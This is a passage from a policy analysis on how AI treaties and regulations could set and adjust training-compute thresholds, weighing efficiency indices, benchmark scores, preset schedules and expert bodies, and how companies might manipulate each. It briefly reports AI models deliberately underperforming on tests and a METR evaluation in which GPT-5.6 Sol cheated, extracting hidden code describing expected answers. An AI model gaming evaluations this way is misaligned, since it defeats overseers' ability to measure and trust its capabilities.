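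*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability also varies between developers, by a factor of up to 61. If efficiency triples each year, that is nearly four years of progress. A ceiling based on average efficiency could therefore be far too high for the most efficient developer, even if the average was right.

The rate is still uncertain in more recent work. Epoch AI's survey, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, ends with a guess of a factor of 10 a year and an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Tadepalli needed the rate to model whether AI research could speed itself up, and still found in October 2026 that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

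### What the disagreement does to a ceiling

In this example, a treaty starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and divides it each year by the measured gain. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' calculation that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft allows to go undeclared, would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days.

| Gain per year | Source | Ceiling after three years (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
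|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^23 | 79 days |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days |
| 10× | Epoch AI, author's guess | 1.0 × 10^21 | 18 hours |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4 hours |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

At a rate of 3 times a year, someone with an undeclared cluster would need almost a month to break the ban, which would give inspectors some chance of detecting it. At 16 times a year, the same violation would take only an afternoon. The formula would keep lowering the ceiling long after inspectors could no longer enforce it, and a government could formally comply without knowing whether anyone on its territory was breaking the ban.

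The model clause avoids this with its floor of 10^22 FLOP, roughly a week's work for such a cluster. It also limits each year's change to a factor of four. Whether the body measured a gain of 6, 16 or 60 times a year, the ceiling after three years would be 10^24 / 4^3, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. With a measured gain of 3 times a year, it would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The limit reduces the gap between the 3× and 60× ceilings from a factor of 8,000 to a factor of 2.4.

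This makes the clause much safer, but mostly because the index is no longer used whenever the measured gain exceeds four. The ceiling then follows a schedule the negotiators chose in advance. If efficiency really is rising 16-fold a year, that ceiling is far too high from the first year on. The true gain would reach a factor of 100 after about 20 months, and from then on no enforceable ceiling would be low enough.

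#### A treaty that changes its own index

The published rates come from years in which researchers were free to look for better methods and companies were buying more chips every year. MIRI's draft would restrict both the research and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress, perhaps substantially. If a method helps only in large runs, people who can't do them won't benefit from the method or discover that it helps.

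If a ban on algorithm research slowed progress, a preset schedule based on the old rate would cut the ceiling faster than necessary, while a measured index would slow down with the research. But a ban wouldn't stop all gains, because much of the past improvement probably came from better training data, as Epoch AI argues. Inspectors could also miss a secret breakthrough and record no gain for that year.

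### The largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold needs only the size of the largest run, which is in principle much easier to measure, but outsiders still know it only roughly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest run was 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, on that trend it would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. A threshold of a tenth of the largest run could therefore be anywhere from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP or higher, which is too vague for a legal duty.

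A regulator with the power to demand records could measure training compute far more accurately. For Llama 3.1 405B, the usual formula and a detailed count differ by about 6%. Disagreements about what to count would matter more. If a fifth of a model's total compute goes to post-training, including it makes the run 25% larger. But the law can settle such disagreements by defining what counts, and a mistake in one year doesn't carry over to the next, because the regulator measures the largest run afresh. This is the only index that officials could measure accurately enough today, provided that companies have to report their compute.

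### Benchmark scores

A benchmark index tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. This requires the score to mean the same thing from year to year, but AI benchmarks don't stay useful for long. For example, when Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

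Once a test is saturated, regulators can't use it to define a higher level of danger and would have to switch to a new one whose scores aren't comparable. The test in this case had also changed, because Epoch AI released a corrected edition in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A law that referred to a score of 50% on Tier 4 would have to say which edition it meant, and somebody would have to retest older models on the corrected edition.

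Scores also depend on how the testers run the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports two results for the model on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. If a treaty had set the dangerous level at 80%, the model would have exceeded it only with the second harness. A developer can also often raise a model's score without further training by paying for more computation during the test, which lets the model spend more time on each answer.

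Scores on an index can quickly lose their meaning when the index is revised, as happened with the Artificial Analysis index. In late 2025, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the cheapest model to score 65 on it would need about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used to score 65.9. By that date, the index had been revised and the world's leading model scored 58, according to the Artificial Analysis page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Nobody can check the prediction against the new scores, and a treaty with the same wording would have had the same problem.

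Combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, are more durable because new tests can replace saturated ones. But Epoch AI has to estimate all the scores jointly, so results for new models can change the scores of old ones. OpenAI's o1 model scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so this shift equals about ten days of progress and hardly matters. A combined scale is also weak as a legal trigger because it averages over many abilities, and a model can be dangerous at one of them while its overall score is modest.

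### When a noisy index beats a fixed number

An index doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. Suppose that efficiency has tripled, so the ceiling should fall to a third. If the treaty leaves the ceiling alone, it is three times too high. If the body measures a gain of 6, the ceiling ends up twice too low, which is a smaller error. If it measures 9, the ceiling is three times too low, so the index is exactly as wrong as doing nothing. If it measures 16, the treaty would have done better with no index. (This treats a ceiling that is too low as being as bad as one that is too high by the same factor, which a government worried about catastrophe might reject.)

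The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let y be the ideal change in the threshold over a year, in orders of magnitude, and x the change that the index produces. Without indexing, the error is y. With it, the error is y − x, and its variance is

Var(y − x) = Var(y) + Var(x) − 2 Cov(x, y)

This is smaller than Var(y) only if

Cov(x, y) > Var(x) / 2

Here Cov(x, y) is the covariance, which is large when the index and the ideal change move together. The index has to move with the ideal change enough to make up for the noise it adds.

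Suppose, for example, that efficiency rises by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude from year to year. The drafters know the average and must choose between writing it into a preset schedule and following a measured index. The ideal change then has a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. If the measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, Var(x) is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The covariance is 0.04, which is more than half of 0.05, so the index helps. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.4, Var(x) is 0.20. The covariance is still 0.04, well under half of 0.20, so the index does worse than the schedule. When the measurement error is independent, the index beats the schedule only if the error's standard deviation is smaller than that of actual progress.

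Current estimates are probably not accurate enough. If we treat the range of 1 to 50 times a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* as a 95% interval, its standard deviation is about 0.43 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.7. True progress would have to vary by more than that from one year to the next for the index to beat a good schedule.

A threshold that never moves is a much weaker competitor, because it misses the average trend as well. In the example with the measurement error of 0.4, the mean squared errors after one year are:

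| Method | Mean squared error (orders of magnitude squared) |
|---|---|
| Preset schedule with the correct average | 0.04 |
| Measured index | 0.16 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.29 |

However, the schedule does better only because its drafters knew the average. If they had assumed a threefold gain each year and the true gain was tenfold, the ceiling would be 37 times too high after three years. An index that the body re-estimates from the base year each time wouldn't accumulate error like this unless the measurement method was biased. Uncertainty about k can cause such a bias, since a body that uses too low a value will overstate the gain every year.

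#### Following an index part of the way

The condition is close to a result economists derived for pollution limits. Newell and Pizer's *Indexed Regulation* (2008) compares a fixed cap on emissions with one that rises and falls with an index such as economic output. It divides the relative variation of the index by that of the ideal cap, and then by the correlation between them. The indexed cap is better if the result is below about two. Rewriting the covariance condition in terms of standard deviations and a correlation gives the same limit of two. As in the example where the body measured 9, the gain disappears once the index moves the limit twice as far as it should.

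When Newell and Pizer applied this test to carbon dioxide and national output, the indexed cap was better for some countries and worse for others. Statistical offices have measured output for decades, so it would be surprising if an AI efficiency index passed easily.

They also studied a more flexible formula with a constant and a separate rate of adjustment, which lets the limit follow the index only part of the way. With the best choice of both numbers, this formula is never worse on average than a fixed limit. *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control* also discusses the best degree of indexing, as well as the choice between no indexing and full indexing. In the AI example, the best rate is Cov(x, y) / Var(x), or 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. If the scheduled gain is 3 and the body measures 9, the measured gain is 3 times the scheduled one. The formula raises this extra factor of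 3 to the power of 0.2, which gives about 1.25. The ceiling therefore falls by a factor of about 3 × 1.25, or 3.7, instead of 9.

Newell and Pizer knew of very few, if any, such formulas in use. For AI, nobody could calculate the right rate, because there is no record of how far the threshold should have moved in past years. Drafters could still choose a rate by judgement, and because the measurements are so noisy, it is more sensible to err on the low side.

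### The same estimates in the hands of a body

Defenders of indexing can fairly answer that a technical body would have to work from the same studies. If those studies leave it unclear whether efficiency is rising 3-fold or 16-fold a year, the body's experts won't know either, and they may take months to agree on a number no better than the median of the published estimates.

But a body can discount an estimate that looks wrong. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of their own result for Llama 3.1 and kept it only because they had no strong reason to leave it out. A committee could give it less weight, and could also notice that one of MIRI's lines depends on two models released a week apart. A formula can handle such problems only if its drafters foresaw them and included a safeguard, such as requiring a median. However, a body that discounts every uncertain estimate will never move the threshold,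 and a frozen threshold came last in the comparison above.

Governments could reduce some of the uncertainty by requiring developers to disclose training compute and by paying for experiments that run old and new methods side by side at several scales, including larger ones than Gundlach and colleagues could afford. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration, so governments have reasons to want the figure even without a treaty. Better data would help a formula at least as much as a committee. Until better data exist, a ban is probably safer if its threshold follows a cautious preset schedule that a body corrects every year or two than if the threshold is divided each year by the latest estimate.

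## Which method is easier to manipulate

Even honest researchers disagree by a factor of about 30 over how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, so a company has a wide range in which to push for the estimate it wants. To manipulate a formula, the company has to change the number that goes into it or how officials measure that number. To manipulate a body, it has to persuade the voting members or give them a reason to vote against their own judgement. Researchers have measured the effects of both kinds of manipulation in other fields.

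### Who gains from distorting each index

Under an efficiency index, developers gain by hiding their best methods. Suppose a treaty starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples in a year, but the technical body sees only published work and the runs it inspects, and measures a doubling. The ceiling falls to 5 × 10^23 instead of 3.3 × 10^23. After three such years, it is 3.4 times as high as it should be. Companies already hide their methods from competitors, and this ordinary secrecy inflates the ceiling by just as much as deliberate concealment would. An investigator who found a hidden method would therefore still have trouble proving intent.

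A developer could also exaggerate how much compute its model took, which would make its methods look worse, but here the ceiling gets in the way. Say a developer uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that needed 9 × 10^23 in the base year, a threefold gain. To make the gain look like 1.5, it would have to report 6 × 10^23, and if this year's ceiling is 5 × 10^23, it would be confessing to an illegal run. (A government that wants its rivals to stop training has the opposite interest, and might publicise inflated claims about efficiency.)

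A frontier-relative threshold depends on the largest training run, so one company can move it for everyone. In Kumar and Manning's data (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025), the largest model of the year accounted for 46% of all training compute in 2020 (OpenAI's GPT-3) and 15% in 2022 (Google's Minerva). If developers spend 2 × 10^27 FLOP on training in a year and the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, a run that uses 15% of the total sets the threshold at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A run that uses 46% sets it at 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as high for the same total compute.

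Training a huge model just to raise the threshold would be expensive. At the hardware prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion. Much of the benefit would go to competitors, whose smaller models would drop below the threshold, while the company would still have to report its own run. The leading developer may even prefer to understate its compute. If it used 10^27 FLOP but reported 5 × 10^26, the threshold would stay at 5 × 10^25 instead of rising to 10^26, and rivals with models between those two thresholds would have to keep filing reports.

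Under an open-weight index, publishing a strong model exempts every closed rival below it from controls. A company could use this to exempt its own newest model. Suppose it has an old model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a better one that took only 2.5 × 10^26 because its training methods were more efficient. If the threshold follows the compute used to train the best published model, the company can publish the old model, raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26 and export the better one without a licence. This is much less likely to work if the threshold follows the minimum compute needed to match the published model, because more efficient methods have lowered that minimum. A foreign government could also pay for a release to undo another country's export controls. Auditors would find nothing false in either case, because the best downloadable model really has improved.

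Under a benchmark index, developers gain if their efficient models score below the dangerous level. They could tune a model to do worse on the test, submit a weaker version, or submit nothing. Models can also underperform on tests. Low scores on skills that customers pay for are bad advertising, so developers have less reason to seek them, but few customers will mind if a model does badly on a test about biological weapons.

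A preset schedule has no measured input to manipulate, so lobbyists have to influence it before it takes effect. They have a lot to gain by doing so, because after ten years a threshold that is halved every year is 58 times as high as one that is divided by three every year. But the argument takes place once, over a number that everyone can see. Afterwards, a company that dislikes the schedule has to get it amended or dispute how inspectors count the company's FLOP.

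### What developers have done with test scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that the organisers let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

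Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. The lowest will score about 20 points too low, and a developer that wanted to stay under a legal threshold could submit that one.

Companies whose models appeared more often on Arena also collected more data from it, and this data is useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely.

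The companies in the study wanted high scores, but a legal threshold would give them a reason to want low ones. The study is good evidence that developers choose among their results when the organisers let them, but not that they would hide abilities from a regulator.

A score can also depend on how the tester handles cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

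The time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if testers count cheating as failure, as METR usually does. It is 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if they discard those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. If a law put a duty on models with a horizon above 24 hours, whether the duty applied would depend on how testers count cheating, which few legislators would think to specify. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so a company could push for different wording and shift the score without changing the model.

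### Heavier cars and smaller banks

Japan sets fuel-economy targets that get easier, in steps, as a car gets heavier. A manufacturer can add a little weight to a car just below a step and give it a lower target. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, counted the excess of cars bunched around the steps and concluded that manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. The extra weight increases fuel use, which the rule was meant to reduce, and makes collisions more dangerous for people outside the car. Using estimates of the resulting deaths, they put the loss very roughly at $1 billion a year.

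The carmakers changed the cars themselves, and a developer that published an old model to raise an open-weight index would likewise change what the public can download. The comparison works best for rules that treat developers differently, such as the proposal to make companies with more efficient methods report smaller runs, which would give every company a reason to look inefficient. The incentive is weaker with a single threshold for everyone, because a developer that raises it shares the benefit with its rivals, whereas a carmaker that added weight got an easier target for its own car.

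International banking supervisors score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and banks with higher scores need more capital to absorb losses. The requirement rises in steps, and most of the score is based on year-end figures. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly scores for EU banks from 2014 to 2020, using data on 166 banks. They found that scores dipped substantially at year-end. Without the dip, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter treatment in at least one year, three by joining the list of systemically important banks and ten by moving up a step. The dip saved those 13 banks an estimated €31 billion or more in required capital a year.

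Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that taxes, fees or customers' own year-end habits could explain some of the dip. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, isolated the effect of the scoring rule using quarterly data on 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks that expected to be just below a step with banks that were above one or far away, before and after the extra capital requirements began in 2016. The two groups behaved alike until then, but afterwards the banks just below a step cut their derivatives business at year-end significantly more. The rule caused about €30 trillion of the yearly dip in the face value of derivatives contracts, which is nearly half of the dip and 3% to 5% of the world market. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, also found larger year-end cuts at banks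 with stronger incentives.

A developer can't temporarily reduce the size of a training run, because the operations already performed stay in the total, but it can choose when to disclose a model. Under the model clause, the technical body measures efficiency every September. A company that finished an unusually efficient model in August could wait until October to disclose it, and the ceiling would stay too high for another year.

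The banks also push each other to shrink, which AI developers would not do under a frontier-relative threshold. A bank's score depends on its share of all the banks' business, so a change at one bank affects the others' scores, as the ECB (2023) explains. When one bank shrinks, the others' scores rise, which gives them more reason to shrink too. A giant training run by one AI developer would raise the threshold and so ease the pressure on its rivals.

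### Pressure on a body

Companies can lobby the governments that control a body, and French and German pressure for a higher EU threshold shows that governments will argue for what companies want. The voting rules determine how many governments a company needs to persuade. Under MIRI's draft, one of the two Council members is enough to undo an emergency cut.

EU fishing quotas give some idea of how far political pressure can move a technical number. Each year, scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea advise on how much of each stock fleets can catch. National ministers then set the binding quotas in three days of closed negotiations. Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, compared about 1,500 quotas from 2001 to 2015 with the advice. The ministers exceeded it about seven times in ten, and the excess averaged 20% a year. (The calculation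 treats quotas below the advice as if they were equal to it, so the net excess was probably smaller.)

Countries tended to get quotas further above the scientific advice when following it would have hurt them more. Scientists advised the largest cuts for Spain and Portugal, which got quotas 37% above the advice. Finland, which could have raised its catches on average while following the advice, got quotas 10% above it. The overall excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but the ministers still exceeded the advice for about seven quotas in ten. For 2016, the excess was 26% for Ireland and 24% for Spain, according to an LSE (2016) article.

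The ministers set around 200 quotas a year and each cares most about a few, so they can readily trade votes. A minister who wants more cod can support a colleague who wants more hake, and both can get quotas above the advice. Carpenter and colleagues can't show that this happened, because the talks are closed. A body that votes on one AI threshold would have less to trade within the meeting. But a government could offer chip exports or lower tariffs in return for a vote, and outsiders would find that even harder to trace.

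An AI threshold set 20% too high would hardly matter when the right number may change by a factor of three in a year. The fishing figures are therefore better evidence of how often governments overrule experts than of how far they would depart from the advice. They may also understate the problem for AI, because fisheries scientists assess fish stocks themselves, while an AI body would depend heavily on developers for access to models and knowledge of how they work.

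METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of that dependence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the evaluators say the review changed none of their conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A formula would have the same weakness if its input came from evaluations done on these terms.

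### Remedies

Audited compute reports are the most straightforward remedy, because auditors can compare them with other records. For example, a company might report a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP while its cloud provider's records show 20,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run used about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have to explain the difference. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, so a regulator could audit all of them. Audits protect a frontier-relative threshold much better than they protect an efficiency index, because auditors can't find a training method that a company has never disclosed or used in an inspected run.

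Drafters can also make the threshold less sensitive to any one company by basing it on the median of the leading developers' largest runs. Suppose those runs used 20, 5, 4, 3 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of the largest is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while a tenth of the median is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The median would be the same if the first company had used half or twice as much compute. Because using the median lowers the threshold, bringing it closer to the smaller developers, drafters might want a larger fraction than a tenth.

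Libor and Euribor, two interest-rate benchmarks used in financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, show how well this kind of protection works. A panel of banks submitted estimates of borrowing costs every day, and the calculating agent dropped the highest and lowest before averaging the rest. Some banks manipulated their submissions anyway. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) uses the actual submissions from 2005 to 2012 to calculate how far banks could have moved the three-month rates, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

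| Benchmark | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | Effect of one bank | Effect of three banks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

A single bank could still move the rate even though the highest and lowest figures were discarded. If a bank switched from a low figure to a high one, the agent would discard the high figure, but another low one would drop out of the average, raising the rate. Using the median instead would have reduced the effect by about a third. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so the panel of seven is the closest parallel, and collusion would be a serious concern. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam (2017) and DIW Berlin concluded that the benchmarks remained vulnerable to cartels even after reforms.

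A treaty could take the median of several estimates of the efficiency gain. Suppose the estimate is 6 from public models, 3 from inspected runs and 2 from a benchmark, so the median is 3. A company that manipulates only the first estimate can't push the median below 2. But the median offers no protection if a company lowers all three estimates by never using its best method in public or inspected work.

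Companies would find it harder to time their disclosures if the body measured the index throughout the year. Garcia and colleagues recommend averages for the bank scores. They report that American rules once moved from quarter-end values towards quarterly averages, and that this undid much of the earlier distortion in capital ratios. The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors responsible for the scores, proposed averages in March 2024, but its 2025 assessment still used year-end data.

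Singh and colleagues want test organisers to publish every score, with no right to withdraw it, and to cap the number of private versions, for instance at three at a time. With the same measurement error as before, the best score from three equally capable versions would be about 8 points too high instead of 20. A regulator would also have to make submission compulsory, or companies could leave out the models they wanted to hide. Secret test questions stop developers from training on the answers, but they don't stop deliberate underperformance. Secrecy can also fail, since some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating revealed information about hidden tests.

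Bodies need different protections from formulas. If a technical body has to publish the threshold it recommends, and governments have to give reasons for choosing another, outsiders can see how much politics has changed the number. Conflict-of-interest rules could bar the body's experts from holding shares in AI companies and make them wait before taking a job at one. Such rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, and they would not apply to the governments that vote. For evaluators, a legal right to access models and publish findings is probably more useful than these rules, because developers could not then block unwelcome findings.

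### Detecting manipulation and undoing it

| Manipulation | How somebody could discover it | How somebody could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an efficient method | A leak, an inspection or a later publication | Measure again; models already trained remain |
| Misreporting compute | Chip and cloud records | Correct the figure and recalculate |
| Publishing a model to raise an open-weight index | The release is public, but the motive may not be | Change the formula; nobody can recall the model |
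| Selecting or lowering test scores | Compulsory submission and retesting | Retest and recalculate |
| Winning a lax preset schedule | Comparison with published forecasts | Amend the treaty |
| Pressing a body to ignore advice | Comparison with published advice | Win another vote |

Political pressure on a body is generally easier to detect than manipulation of an index, as long as the body's experts publish their recommendation. Anyone could compare the fishing quotas ministers set with the scientists' advice. With Libor, Eisl and colleagues thought manipulation was virtually impossible to prove from the submissions alone, because honest estimates varied so much. Prosecutors relied on the banks' emails and phone calls. An efficiency index has the same problem, since a low estimate could come from a hidden method or from ordinary error.

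A false input to a formula is easier to undo than a bad decision by a body. Once somebody finds the hidden method or corrects the compute report, a formula that recalculates from the base year gives the right threshold without a vote. The governments on a body that wanted the wrong number can vote for it again, as the ministers did with fishing quotas even though the advice was public. The formula loses this advantage if the formula itself is flawed. Garcia and colleagues described the year-end loophole in 2021, and the supervisors were still using the same snapshot four years later.

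For a ban, where companies have most to gain from a higher threshold, a preset schedule is the hardest method to manipulate once it is in force, and an efficiency index or a benchmark index is probably the easiest. For a reporting duty, a frontier-relative threshold is reasonably safe if it uses audited figures from several developers. A body that decides by consensus among governments with large AI companies is also easy to manipulate, because a company can keep the old threshold in place by winning over just one of them.

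## Which method lets companies plan ahead

A preset schedule is easy to plan around and hard to manipulate because anyone can read next year's number in the law. But a company also wants to know whether its own model will be above the threshold and how much notice it will get before a change. If the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, for example, a developer can know the formula and still not know whether the law will cover its next model.

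The notice a company needs depends on what it has to decide. Buying hardware takes longest. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that buyers waited up to eleven months for Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, and three to four months by February 2024. A company without a data centre also has to build one. xAI says it built the first part of its Colossus site in 122 days, which is unusually fast. Training is quicker than buying hardware. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 69 days.

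A few weeks' notice is therefore enough for a reporting duty, since the developer only has to prepare documents. For a ban, a company would want at least a year's notice, and probably two, because if it learns of a lower ceiling after ordering its chips, it may own hardware it can't fully use.

### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

If a threshold never changes, each company can easily tell whether its model is covered, but the regulator has trouble predicting its workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that workload up to 2028. They assumed that the compute used for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure averages an estimate of 3.4-fold growth with the 6.3-fold growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023, giving the lower number three times the weight. They assigned 40% of the total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

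They divided the training compute among models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the compute. They let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50%, ran the simulation 1,000 times, and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives the median count at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

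| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals include models from earlier years. Going by the medians, about 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, so the yearly work of a regulator with a fixed threshold more than doubles.

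The forecast is much steadier with a frontier-relative threshold. The median forecast stays at around 7 new models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest model, 15 within one order, and 21 to 22 within one and a half. But the intervals are wide. For 2028, the interval for models within one order of magnitude runs from 7 to 35.

The steady count also depends on the largest training run continuing to grow. For 2024, Kumar and Manning estimate 31 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, about twice the later figure. The largest model in their data for that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was smaller than Google's Gemini Ultra from 2023. When the largest run stops growing, other developers catch up and more of them fall under the rule.

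Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from those same years, so this is a fairly weak test. They also warn that their database includes only notable models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low than too high. The number of models a law covers could also differ from these estimates, since some developers sell only in China and some companies may acquire duties by modifying other people's models.

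### A steady count but an uncertain threshold

The frontier-relative rule keeps the number of covered models roughly constant by raising the threshold whenever someone trains a model larger than any before it. A company can't easily predict those increases, because they depend on rivals' unpublished plans. Suppose developers use a total of 10^28 FLOP for training in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if that run used 5% of the total, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP if it used 50%. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP therefore can't tell whether the rule will cover it.

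This uncertainty is less harmful than it looks, because a threshold based on the largest training run to date can only rise. A company whose planned run is below today's threshold can be sure of staying below it. A company above it can prepare for the duties, though it may waste some money on compliance if the threshold later rises past its run. The regulator has to publish the current threshold, or smaller companies won't know whether they are below it.

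Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator fixes the reference run for three months at a time, so companies know the exact threshold for that period. A regulator could fix it for a year instead, but if the largest run grows fourfold in that time, the threshold will be a quarter of what it should be by the end. If the threshold triggers a reporting duty, setting it too low mostly means extra reports.

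An open-weight index makes it hard for a company to classify even a finished model. To claim the exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters had to compare a closed model with the best published one, which ArentFox Schiff warned might give them "a headache (or nightmares)". A BIS ruling would settle one model's status, but it wouldn't help a company decide what to train next, because a competitor could publish a stronger model at any time.

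A formula makes a threshold predictable only while the law containing it remains in force. Companies could foresee the AI Diffusion rule's threshold more easily than the rule's early end. *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (Geltzer, 2025) reports that, only two days before most duties were due to start, the Commerce Department signalled that it would rescind the rule. Companies that had spent four months preparing had done so for nothing.

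### A two-year plan

Suppose a ban starts at 10^26 FLOP, and a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP two years from now. It would need about 2,400 chips for two months, at the speed assumed above for Meta's chips. The company has to decide now whether to buy them.

| Method | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | What the company can know today |
|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule, dividing by 3 each year | 1.1 × 10^25 | The exact number |
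| Efficiency index, with gains of 3× to 6× a year | 2.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | A range, if the estimates are right |
| The same index, limited to a factor of 4 a year | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | The lowest possible number |
| Decision by a body | 10^26 if it does nothing | Only the current number |

With the preset schedule, the company can buy the chips. With the unlimited index, the outcome depends on how fast efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues give two central estimates. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold falls by a factor of 9 and the planned run is legal. If it rises sixfold each year, the threshold falls by a factor of 36 and the run is illegal. The maximum step solves this company's problem because even the lowest possible threshold is above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For planning, the limit on each step matters more than the accuracy of the index.

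A company could fairly object that this comparison is too hard on the index. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the company needs far less compute to build the same product, so it can still sell a model as capable as the ban allowed at the start. An accurate efficiency index therefore lets a company foresee how capable its models may be but not how many chips to buy, whereas a preset schedule tells it how much compute it may use but leaves the resulting capability uncertain. However, the index preserves a company's capability only if its own methods improve as fast as the average. If they improve more slowly, its compute limit falls faster than its efficiency rises, and it can no longer build a model as capable as before.

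It is harder to judge how well companies can plan when a body sets the threshold, because the body may leave it at 10^26 FLOP for both years, or keep it there for the first year and make one large cut in the second. A company that assumed the EU's threshold would stay the same would have been right every year so far, while the Commission's review remained unsettled. This stability is of limited use to a company near the threshold, which can't tell whether the next year will be different.

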